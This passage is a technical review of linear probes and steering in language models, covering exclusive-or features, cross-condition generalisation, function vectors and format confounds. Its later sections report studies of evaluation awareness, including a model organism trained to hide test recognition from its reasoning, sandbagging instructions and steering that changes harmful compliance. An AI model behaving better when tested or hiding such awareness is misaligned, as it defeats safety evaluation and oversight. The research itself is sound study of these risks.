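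In the shuffled network, some probes scored well below 50%, which should not happen on a balanced task. The discussion traced this to the small dataset, which had 1,500 plain and 1,500 negated statements. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set includes all five true statements and three of the false ones, a probe may learn that "India" means "true", and it will then be wrong about the two false statements left for testing. Marks repeated the probing with 10,000 inputs to check that such scores did not recur. The artefact lowers test accuracy, so it can't explain the nearly perfect scores.

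Another researcher tried to replicate the result on a different model, using the exclusive-or of "Alice" and whether an Amazon review was positive. Probes were over 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% accurate on the exclusive-or, no better than the baseline. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, probes beat 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. So probes can't always read the exclusive-or of two features, even when they can read each feature separately.

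### Why the exclusive-or might be there

One explanation is interference. An attention head, a part of a layer that copies information between tokens, has a fixed amount of attention to divide among them. If the same head helps to record both "Alice" and "not", it copies less information about "Alice" when "not" is also present. The record of "Alice" then differs slightly depending on whether "not" is present, and a probe can detect that difference if it is systematic. If this is right, the exclusive-or should be faint, which fits what Marks saw. "Not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth.

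Another explanation is that early layers compute many functions that might be useful, and later layers select the ones the text requires. If so, exclusive-or features should be rarer in a network trained to be sparse.

Marks gave most weight to a third possibility, that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with combinations of the two. If a and b are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, then

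a xor b = a + b − 2(a and b)

A model that stores "first name Michael *and* last name Jordan" as a separate number therefore makes the exclusive-or readable at no extra cost.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) works this out in a toy network for computing the "and" of pairs of inputs. A linear readout can recover either a single input or an exclusive-or, but the exclusive-or needs a weight vector about 2.4 times as long, counting each group of similar neurons once. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either signal will tend to favour the single input.

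### Measuring transfer to new conditions

Marks had doubted Shah's claim because it seemed to imply that probes should not generalise. Suppose we train a probe for feature B only on examples where feature A is off. In those examples, B and the exclusive-or of A and B always have the same value, so the probe uses both directions. When A is on, the exclusive-or is the opposite of B. If the two directions vary equally, they cancel out and accuracy falls to 50%. Yet a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:". Shah answered that basic features probably vary more than their exclusive-ors.

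Marks also pointed out that 20 features have over a million exclusive-ors if you include those of three or more features. Shah expected the signal to fade as more features are combined.

Neuroscientists had already developed measures for this kind of transfer. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys that had to notice when the rules of a task changed without warning. To measure *cross-condition generalisation*, they trained a linear decoder for one variable under some combinations of the other variables and tested it on combinations not used in training. Ordinary held-out accuracy doesn't measure this, because the training and test examples come from the same combinations.

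Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with four conditions, one for each combination of two variables. If the four average responses lie at random places in a high-dimensional space, a decoder can read either variable and their exclusive-or, but transfer is at chance. If they lie at the corners of a square, as in the first section's exclusive-or example, both variables transfer perfectly but the decoder can't read the exclusive-or. Pushing the corners out of the plane makes the exclusive-or readable, and both variables still transfer well. LLaMA's activations for "Alice" and "not" may look like this distorted square.

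Bernardi and colleagues also use the *parallelism score*, which compares directions and needs no trained decoder. For two conditions, let u₁ be the difference between the class averages in the first and u₂ the difference in the second. The score is their cosine,

α = (u₁ · u₂) / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖)

so it is 1 when the concept has the same direction in both conditions, 0 when the directions are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

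### A readable exclusive-or that does not transfer

Suppose feature A sits at +1 or −1 on one axis, feature B at +1 or −1 on a second, and their exclusive-or at +0.3 or −0.3 on a third. Every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The average activations are

| A | B | Exclusive-or | Average activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | false | (−1, −1, −0.3) |
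| off | on | true | (−1, 1, 0.3) |
| on | off | true | (1, −1, 0.3) |
| on | on | false | (1, 1, −0.3) |

A probe trained on all four combinations to predict the exclusive-or uses the third coordinate. Each class average is 3 standard deviations from the boundary, so the probe is 99.9% accurate.

Suppose instead that the probe is trained only on examples where A is off. The difference between the class averages is (0, 2, 0.6), so the probe's weights are proportional to (0, 1, 0.3), and it makes practically no mistakes on such examples. Where A is on, the average example with a true exclusive-or is at (1, −1, 0.3) and scores −1 + 0.09 = −0.91. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 0.104, so this average is nearly 9 standard deviations on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and the probe is almost always wrong where A is on.

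A probe for B trained on the same examples has the same weights, because the two labels are identical when A is off. When A is on, its average score is 0.91 if B is on and −0.91 if B is off, so it is almost always right. By symmetry, a probe for A trained where B is off transfers equally well.

In the new condition, every wrong answer about the exclusive-or is a right answer about B, so the two accuracies always add up to 100%. The feature with the stronger signal transfers, so if B had been at ±0.3 and the exclusive-or at ±1, the exclusive-or would have transferred instead of B. Training on both values of A removes the ambiguity, and the weights for B become (0, 1, 0).

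The parallelism score for B is (4 − 0.36)/(4 + 0.36), or 0.83, and for the exclusive-or it is −0.83. (The previous section had the same formula for truth and association, because association there is the exclusive-or of truth and "not", apart from its sign.) Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, connect this score to the error of a difference-of-means probe in a new condition:

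error ≈ Φ(−αL / 2σ)

Here L is the distance between the class averages in the new condition, σ is the noise along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the example, L is 2.09 and σ is 0.1, which again gives nearly 9 standard deviations.

The formula assumes that we move the probe's cut-off to the midpoint between the classes in the new condition. Without that adjustment, a probe can perform at chance even when the parallelism score is 1, if the new condition shifts every activation along the probe's direction. A high parallelism score therefore can't replace a transfer test.

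Transfer accuracy well below 50% can reveal a reversed direction, as it does with truth probes on negated statements. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, researchers trained a decoder to tell from brain activity whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. When they applied it to activity about a target the person had not chosen to chase, it scored 0.32, significantly below chance. They conclude that the brain encoded the two positions along a shared axis but in opposite directions.

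Exclusive-ors can generalise over other variables. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a decoder for an exclusive-or transferred well between two sets of stimuli, starting at the earliest stage of learning. We therefore need to say which variable a concept generalises over.

### Language models that infer a hidden rule

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both measures to a text version of the monkeys' task. On each trial, a model saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and had to answer "left" or "right". The prompt included a record of the earlier trials. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words swapped without warning. A model that infers the swap from its first mistake can answer correctly the first time each of the other words appears under the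 new rule.

Zeng and Wang tested eleven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In 16.2% of sessions, the models made this inference more often than chance. The table compares those sessions with the others. To test whether the rule generalised, they trained a probe to identify it from activations for two of the words and tested the probe on the other two.

| Probe target | Inference in session | Decoding accuracy | Cross-condition generalisation | Parallelism score |
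| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word | no | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| Word | yes | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.966 |
| Hidden rule | no | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.407 |
| Hidden rule | yes | 0.862 | 0.850 | 0.495 |

Zeng and Wang conclude that successful inference goes with a more abstract representation of the rule. However, while generalisation rises by 0.096, ordinary decoding accuracy rises nearly as much, by 0.074. The better generalisation could therefore result mostly from the rule being easier to decode.

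Just before each word appeared, decoding accuracy and generalisation for the rule were both near 0.90, even in sessions without inference. A probe could decode the rule in a form that generalised, even though the models failed to apply it to new words after a swap. But if most of the trials in these averages came long after a swap, we could learn little from them about the moment when the models needed to infer the new rule.

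The interventions give stronger evidence. Fine-tuning the models on other sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1% and generalisation for the rule from 0.591 to 0.666. Zeng and Wang also trained models only to make the directions for rule, response and outcome more parallel, which raised the share to 43.2%. Applying this constraint to higher layers improved accuracy on the first inference trial by 0.21, compared with 0.05 for lower layers. But the constraint uses the correct labels, so it may also teach the models something about the task. Repeating the training with scrambled labels would show how much the geometry contributes.

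### Stored along a line, but not readable by one

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two claims that people often treat as the same. *Linear representation* means that the activation h is a sum of m fixed feature directions aᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's value zᵢ, much like the sums that a sparse autoencoder fits. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature has a linear probe bᵢ for which bᵢ · h is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

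The probe for one feature also picks up every other active feature j in proportion to bᵢ · aⱼ. If up to k features are active at once, these errors can add up, so each overlap must be below about ε/k. Overlaps between random directions in d dimensions are typically around 1/√d, so d has to grow roughly as k². Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant, and that no arrangement of directions works with far fewer. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k). If the number of active features rises from 10 to 100, a linear probe needs roughly a hundred times as many dimensions, while the best nonlinear decoder needs only about ten times as many. A model can therefore store features linearly that no linear probe can read accurately.

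Like the tilted truth probes in the previous section, these probes don't have to point in the same directions as their features. Garg and colleagues construct a set in which every feature direction shares one large component and every probe shares another, at right angles to the first. If the shared components are three times as long as the individual ones, a feature and its probe have a cosine of about 0.1, while two unrelated features have a cosine of 0.9. The probes still work because the shared components cancel out of every readout. This can't happen if all the features and probes have lengths close to 1.

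If activations are such a sum, a linear probe can read the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" only if some other stored feature varies with it. That feature could be "Alice *and* 'not'" or a mixture of many others, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model stores the exclusive-or as a feature.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

A probe can read the exclusive-or, but the feature may not be general or useful to the model. The opposite conflict arises when a component affects behaviour but its activations are not arranged by concept.

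A prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" gets a language model to produce an antonym from examples alone, which researchers call in-context learning. A few attention heads account for much of this ability, and the sum of their outputs is called a function vector. Adding this vector to another prompt can make the model perform the same task, so researchers have often taken function vectors to encode the concept itself.

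Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect. They presented each concept as open-ended examples in English, as open-ended examples in another language and as multiple-choice questions. They then ranked the attention heads of four Llama and Qwen models in two ways:

- For *causal effect*, they scrambled the examples in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The top heads form the function vector.
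- For *invariance*, they compared a head's outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether pairs with the same concept were more similar, whatever their format. This is representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. The top heads form what they call a concept vector.

The two top-five lists had no heads in common in any model. Among the top 100, the overlap ranged from 6 heads in Llama 3.1 70B to 39 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The two sets are therefore largely separate, although the overlap is about three to seven times the number expected by chance.

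In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different concepts in the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but those for the same concept were almost orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept but retained some information about format.

The reported cosines are compatible with a concept representation that is linearly accessible across formats, although Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors hold none. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, with all the parts at right angles to each other. Different concepts in one format then have a cosine of 9/10, and the same concept in two formats has a cosine of 1/10, much like the reported pattern. The difference between "antonym" and "plural" is still identical in both formats, so the parallelism score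 is 1. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would test whether real function vectors have this structure.

Patching between formats gives some evidence that the formats share something. When Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23. In the other direction, the largest effect was 0.02. No concept-vector head was among the top five in any combination of formats.

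### Steering with each vector

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed three examples of one concept with two English-to-French translations. The models tended to continue translating, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the first concept. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

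| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

("Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet".) The function vector also transfers the format of the prompts it came from, while the concept vector favours "sweet" each time. This example is favourable to both methods because Opiełka and colleagues chose the number of heads and the steering strength using antonym prompts. Across the other concepts and models, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent ones.

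Concept vectors built from English prompts also made the model produce Spanish antonyms when the examples were in Spanish, but they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a concept already present in the prompt, whereas function vectors can introduce one.

The steering results don't show that the model normally relies on the concept-vector heads. The vectors were 10 to 15 times the heads' average summed output, and adding vectors that large can have effects that the heads never have by themselves. Patching, by contrast, could have missed heads that matter only in combination, because it restored one head at a time. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the concept-vector heads detect the concept for the function-vector heads to act on, or belong to a separate backup mechanism.

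## Reasoning types and evaluation awareness: when format explains the result

In the experiments on function vectors, every concept appeared in several formats, so the researchers could check whether the vectors varied with the concept or the format. Many probing datasets don't allow this check. If all the deductive problems come from one dataset and all the inductive problems from another, a probe for reasoning type can succeed by detecting which dataset a problem came from, and the activations will form clean clusters for the same reason.

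### Three reasoning types from three datasets

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* created this situation deliberately, because researchers usually compare types of reasoning in this way. The study gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers, 250 problems of each type:

- *Deductive* problems came from LogiQA 2.0, which has logic questions with a passage of text and four options.
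- *Inductive* problems came from ARC-Challenge, which has science questions with four options.
- *Abductive* problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, came from αNLI and had two options.

At layer 32, a linear probe reading the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out problems. The geometry was just as clean. A two-dimensional plot showed three separate clusters, and the average activations of any two types were farther apart than the typical radius of a cluster. Fewer than 1.5% of the points fell inside another type's region, a measure known as hull contamination. (Here a point counted as inside a region if it was about as close to that type's points as they were to each other.)

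A probe for the source dataset was also 100% accurate, as it had to be, because the two sets of labels differ only in their names. When the researchers kept only the two datasets with four options, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, so the number of options wasn't the only cue. The researchers also report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options. That looks like an error, since such a classifier could identify every abductive problem and guess between the other two types, which would give 66.7%.

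### Removing the dataset also removes the label

To measure how much of the separation came from format, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts each activation from its dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder, or residual:

r = h − ĥ(dataset, options, length)

Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. The study concludes that format explains the entire separation.

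But accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen represented reasoning types perfectly. Suppose one coordinate of the activation were 1 for deduction, 0 for induction and −1 for abduction, regardless of dataset or format. Every LogiQA problem would have a 1 there, every ARC problem a 0 and every αNLI problem a −1. The regression could predict this coordinate exactly from the dataset, so the residual would be zero and the new probe could do no better than chance.

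The same thing happens with less tidy activations. A regression whose inputs identify the dataset predicts at least each dataset's average activation, so subtracting its predictions makes all three averages equal (apart from a small effect of the penalty in ridge regression, the method used here). By the LEACE theorem, no linear probe trained with a convex loss can then beat a constant guess on average. The fall to 33.5% therefore confirms that the subtraction worked, but it can't show whether the lost signal was format or reasoning.

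The researchers acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. But this would still remove the average difference between abduction and the other types of reasoning, because all the abductive problems have two options and all the others have four. With this data, no regression can separate the effect of abduction from the effect of the number of options. A better test would use several datasets for each type of reasoning and evaluate the probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on, or label different types of reasoning within one dataset, which the researchers recommend for future work.

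The study also compared Qwen's written solutions with short descriptions of the three reasoning types, assigning each solution to the type whose description had the most similar activations by cosine similarity. The assignment matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. The researchers call this only marginally above chance and infer that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets. With 750 problems, however, 42.5% is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance. The excess could come from differences in reasoning or from vocabulary, since a solution to a logic question naturally contains more words like "premise".

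### Steering and random directions

Steering could provide evidence unavailable from the regression. If the direction between two types of reasoning only encodes the dataset, adding it to the activations shouldn't change how the model reasons. When the researchers added the difference between two types' average activations while Qwen worked on problems it had previously got wrong, it answered 40.0% of them correctly.

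By itself this means little, because any large push can change a model's answers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models from one language to another, describes a standard control that adds a random vector of the same length as the steering vector at the same layer. The activations in that study have 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction of interest. The control therefore gives an equally large push with almost none of the relevant content.

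On Qwen, 20 random directions corrected an average of 31.7% of the mistakes. Lucky guesses could explain much of this. If a random direction makes the model drop a wrong answer to a four-option question and pick another option at random, the new answer will be right a third of the time.

The study calculated the p-value as

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of random directions and k is how many did at least as well as the real one. Here 5 of the 20 did, so p = 6/21, or 0.286, which is far from significant.

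This is weak evidence that the direction has no effect. The percentages correspond to 6 corrected problems out of 15 for the real direction and an average of 4.75 for the random ones. With 20 random directions, p can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, so even one tie would have made the result non-significant. The outcome measure is also a poor match for the claim, because Qwen might represent a problem as deductive and use that information, yet still not solve it more often after a push towards induction.

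A random-direction control can give a much clearer result with more data. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned direction for correctness changed performance on 617 held-out questions by 9.1 percentage points. Steering along a random direction changed it by −0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the learned direction by −0.3.

Having a larger effect than random directions doesn't show that a direction carries the intended concept. Like the random removals in the BERT experiments, a random push mostly moves activations along directions in which they hardly vary, so a direction for answer format might easily have a larger effect. For the reasoning types, a stricter control would be the direction between two *deductive* datasets, which would capture differences in format but not in type.

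### Probes for evaluation awareness

The same confound matters more for evaluation awareness, a model's sensitivity to whether it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Researchers can look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 did (45.5% against 12.5%), but it was less likely to mention them unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%). A working probe could detect the awareness that models don't mention.

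In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a probe in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their preferred version used simple questions about whether the model was being tested, each followed by "yes" or "no". The probe's direction was the average difference between the activations at the two answers. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

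Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as evaluation and half as deployment (real use). Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length, 0.598 for one based on the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. They conclude that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation awareness and doesn't just exploit spurious correlations. But they had chosen the probe's layer by its performance on these same prompts, so the 0.816 is somewhat optimistic.

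The probe flagged as tests most prompts from several evaluations of deceptive behaviour, including 100% of those about insider trading and 94.2% of those about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It also flagged some real requests that looked like benchmark questions, such as one to find the non-repeating elements in a list of numbers. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting.

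Length and special characters are weak baselines. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts from the same 400 prompts and obtained an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out ones. The evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, in which "choice" and "would" are common, while the deployment prompts are real requests with more words like "write" and "me". Unlike the probe, the word-count classifier learned from labelled examples of this dataset, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The result still shows that any direction related to the wording or source of a prompt could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts.

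Noël also measured how well a direction with no information about evaluation would score. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) had applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to eleven smaller models and reported best-layer AUROCs from 0.586 to 0.873. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, scored highest, but it was right only 50.8% of the time when asked directly whether a prompt was an evaluation.

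Manek's directions, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, are averages of differences between pairs of answers. Noël reversed the sign of each difference at random before averaging, so the result no longer pointed from deployment to evaluation. A direction's score is the distance of its best layer's AUROC from 0.5. The scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's scores on the four models checked. For Qwen2.5-7B, Manek's score was 0.190, and the scrambled directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt layout.

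These results are much higher than the 0.517 from random directions in the earlier study, but the two controls measure different things. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so random directions average about 0.5 however well each one separates the classes. Noël's score, like Manek's, ignores the sign and takes the best of many layers, so the scrambled directions give a fair baseline for Manek's results. Noël didn't test the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where a probe could still do much better than scrambled directions.

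### Crossing format with context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates a prompt's format from its context, which is whether the prompt is for evaluation or real use. The standard approach compares benchmark questions with ordinary conversations, so format and context change together. Devbunova added evaluation prompts in conversational format and real-use prompts in benchmark format, then probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

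| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, conversational | First lines of dialogues in MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, conversational | Users' first messages in ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT messages rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

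(MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are collections of exam and school questions, MuTual is a test of reasoning about dialogues, and ShareGPT is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.)

The standard probe, trained on the first and third groups, misclassifies almost every prompt in the other two. It classifies prompts by format and ignores context. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Formal tone can't explain it either, because the probe still classified almost all the ShareGPT messages as deployment after they were rewritten in academic prose without a benchmark layout.

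Small artefacts of rewriting affected the probe's results. DeepSeek had filled in answers in some of the rewritten prompts, and the standard probe at first classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94% or 95%.

The standard probe's failure doesn't imply that Llama has no signal for context. Suppose format puts an activation at +3 or −3 on one axis (benchmark or conversational), and context puts it at +1 or −1 on a second (evaluation or deployment). Each coordinate has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. The standard training groups are then centred at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), so a difference-of-means probe has weights proportional to (3, 1). The average deployment prompt in benchmark format is at (3, −1) and scores

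3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8

which is about 5 standard deviations on the evaluation side of the boundary. With all four groups in the training data, format cancels out of the difference of means and the weights become proportional to (0, 1). Every average is now 2 standard deviations from the boundary, on the correct side, and the probe is 97.7% accurate. If context had no signal at all, the standard probe would make the same mistakes, but the probe trained on all four groups would have to guess.

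Each of the four groups comes from a different source, so the last column of the table, which this reading takes as evidence that Llama registers context, could instead reflect differences between sources. A probe would get the same scores if it learned to recognise MuTual's dialogues and human-written exam questions as one class and ShareGPT messages and DeepSeek's rewrites as the other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually split four groups with different averages into any two pairs. Devbunova's test set contained new prompts from the same sources, so it couldn't expose this shortcut.

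The conversational evaluation prompts make the shortcut quite plausible. Devbunova used only the first line of each MuTual dialogue and calls this an approximation. Without the question or answer options, each line is just a piece of conversation, so it isn't clear how Llama could detect that it came from a test. The probe still classified 100% of these lines as evaluation.

One could check this by training a probe on a meaningless split, with original benchmark questions and ShareGPT conversations in one class, and MuTual lines and rewritten messages in the other. If that probe were also about 98% accurate, the original result would show only that the four sources are distinguishable.

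Neither of Devbunova's probes classified any prompt from two safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. These tests consist largely of harmful requests, which may look like ordinary use, so a model could fail to represent them as tests. In contrast, Nguyen and colleagues' probe flagged most prompts in three of the four deception tests they tried. The studies used different models and tests, but the contrast is another reason not to treat evaluation-awareness probes as interchangeable.

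Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models to judge whether each of Devbunova's prompts was an evaluation. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, so it couldn't tell evaluation from deployment without format as a clue. On ordinary transcripts, where format is a clue, it had scored 0.644. Either Llama holds accurate information about context that it can't report, or the second probe in the table detects which source each prompt came from. Nayan and colleagues prefer the first kind of explanation for their own probes, whose AUROC stayed above 0.98 on rewritten prompts even though the models' own judgements fell below chance. But rewriting can leave traces of the original source, so this result doesn't rule out the second kind.

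### Labels that vary within a dataset

Labels based on the source of a prompt also record why someone wrote it, not whether the model represented it as a test. Someone using a deployed chatbot might try it out with trick questions, and a model might represent a benchmark question as homework.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this with a "model organism", a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional models that write "§" in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation or the marker in its reasoning. The marker therefore labels each prompt by how the model responded to it. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the marker. In every column, the prompt identified the model as one of the fictional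 ones.

| Prompts | No further statement | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| Triggers (harmful requests with realistic or made-up web addresses) | 4.8 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
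| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

Telling the model about the evaluation affects its use of the marker, which is good evidence that the marker isn't just a label for exam questions. When the model isn't told, however, it mostly relies on test-like format. Its marker tends to appear on prompts that the original Qwen describes as test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on those it describes as possible tests of its behaviour by a user (−0.09). A multiple-choice layout is a reasonable clue that a prompt is a test, and a model may use it as one, but a probe that detects the layout can't show whether the model has concluded that the prompt is a test.

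Donnelly and colleagues built ten linear probes on the original Qwen, so that none could learn the marker's meaning, and used them to predict the marker from the new model's activations. The best results came from just before the model began its reasoning. The most successful probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts:

- 0.850 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks
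- 0.794 on WildChat
- 0.527 on Triggers
- 0.512 on EvalAwareBench, a benchmark for evaluation awareness

The prompts in each set all come from one benchmark or collection, so recognising the source doesn't help. Format can still help on BIG-Bench Hard, where every prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. WildChat is the only other set on which the best probe clearly beats chance. Two other kinds of tool did moderately well overall at best, and the better one, which translates activations into likely words, had a median of 0.717.

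The low scores don't show that the information is missing. Fine-tuning may have changed how Qwen represents evaluation, which would make probes built on the original model less accurate. Training a probe on the marker itself and testing it on other benchmarks would show whether a linear probe could do better. But 0.661 is the best median across ten probes and several positions, so that score may be partly due to chance.

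Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar drop when they moved from comparing datasets to comparing prompts within one. They built probes for six models from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the user was real or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probes separated the honesty benchmark MASK from WildChat with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Within MASK, probe scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to say it was being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than for random directions. But at least 93.9% of outputs showed no sign of the model mentioning testing, so this test would have detected only a strong relationship.

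### Steering evaluation awareness

Steering gives better evidence that models use something related to evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Python type hints (notes on the kind of data a program handles) during evaluation but not deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints.

The steering results in the table use a direction from that work, built from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts. The direction predicts the marker no better than chance when used as a probe (median AUROC 0.485), but steering with it raises the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way lowers the rate to 0.2%. General disruption would be unlikely to raise the rate one way and lower it the other. Truth probes showed the reverse mismatch, where a direction that classified statements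 well could have little effect on the model's answers.

Heidari and colleagues also changed what models wrote by adding a probe's direction to the activations. They rated each output from 0, for no sign of evaluation awareness, to 3, for strategic adaptation to a test. At the most effective settings, the average rating rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The main results don't include a comparison with random directions of the same length, which matters because the added vectors could be as long as the average activation. A direction built from prompts about evaluators might also make a model mention evaluation without changing how it interprets its situation.

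Changes in other behaviour are more informative. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained probes on passages of reasoning in which a model did or didn't suspect a test, then used them to edit the model's weights. In QwQ-32B, the share of reasoning that mentioned a test fell from 17.7% to 0.81% or rose to 57.9%, depending on the direction of the edit. Making Qwen3-32B less aware of testing doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. The effect on harmful behaviour differed between models. Nayan and colleagues report that steering affected three other tasks, while random controls did not.

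Nguyen and colleagues had less success. They told Llama to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy, which counts as a recovery of (25 − 15.6)/(58.6 − 15.6), or 22%. The features may therefore have done little more than disrupt Llama's answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their probe failed because Llama didn't use evaluation awareness to underperform, which is plausible since the prompt had told it to underperform.

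### What a crossed design adds

Geometric measures can't correct for a confounded dataset, because they describe the same activations that the probe reads. The table uses the earlier example, with format at ±3 and noise of 0.5 on each axis, to compare a model that places context at ±1 with one that doesn't encode context. The Fisher ratio is calculated from scores along the line between the class averages, and the silhouette score ignores noise.

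| Design | Measure | Context at ±1 | No context signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark evaluation against conversational deployment | Fisher ratio | 80 | 72 |
| Benchmark evaluation against conversational deployment | silhouette | 1 | 1 |
| All four combinations | Fisher ratio | 8 | 0 |
| All four combinations | silhouette | 0.28 | 0 |

In the first design, which confounds format with context, evaluation and deployment look well separated even if the model encodes only format. The clusters for Qwen's reasoning types are real, but they have the same problem, because they would look much the same whether or not the model distinguished deduction from induction. In the crossed design, the same measures respond to context, and the separation looks much weaker even when the model encodes the difference between evaluation and deployment. A crossed design can therefore provide better evidence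 than a confounded one even when its score is lower.

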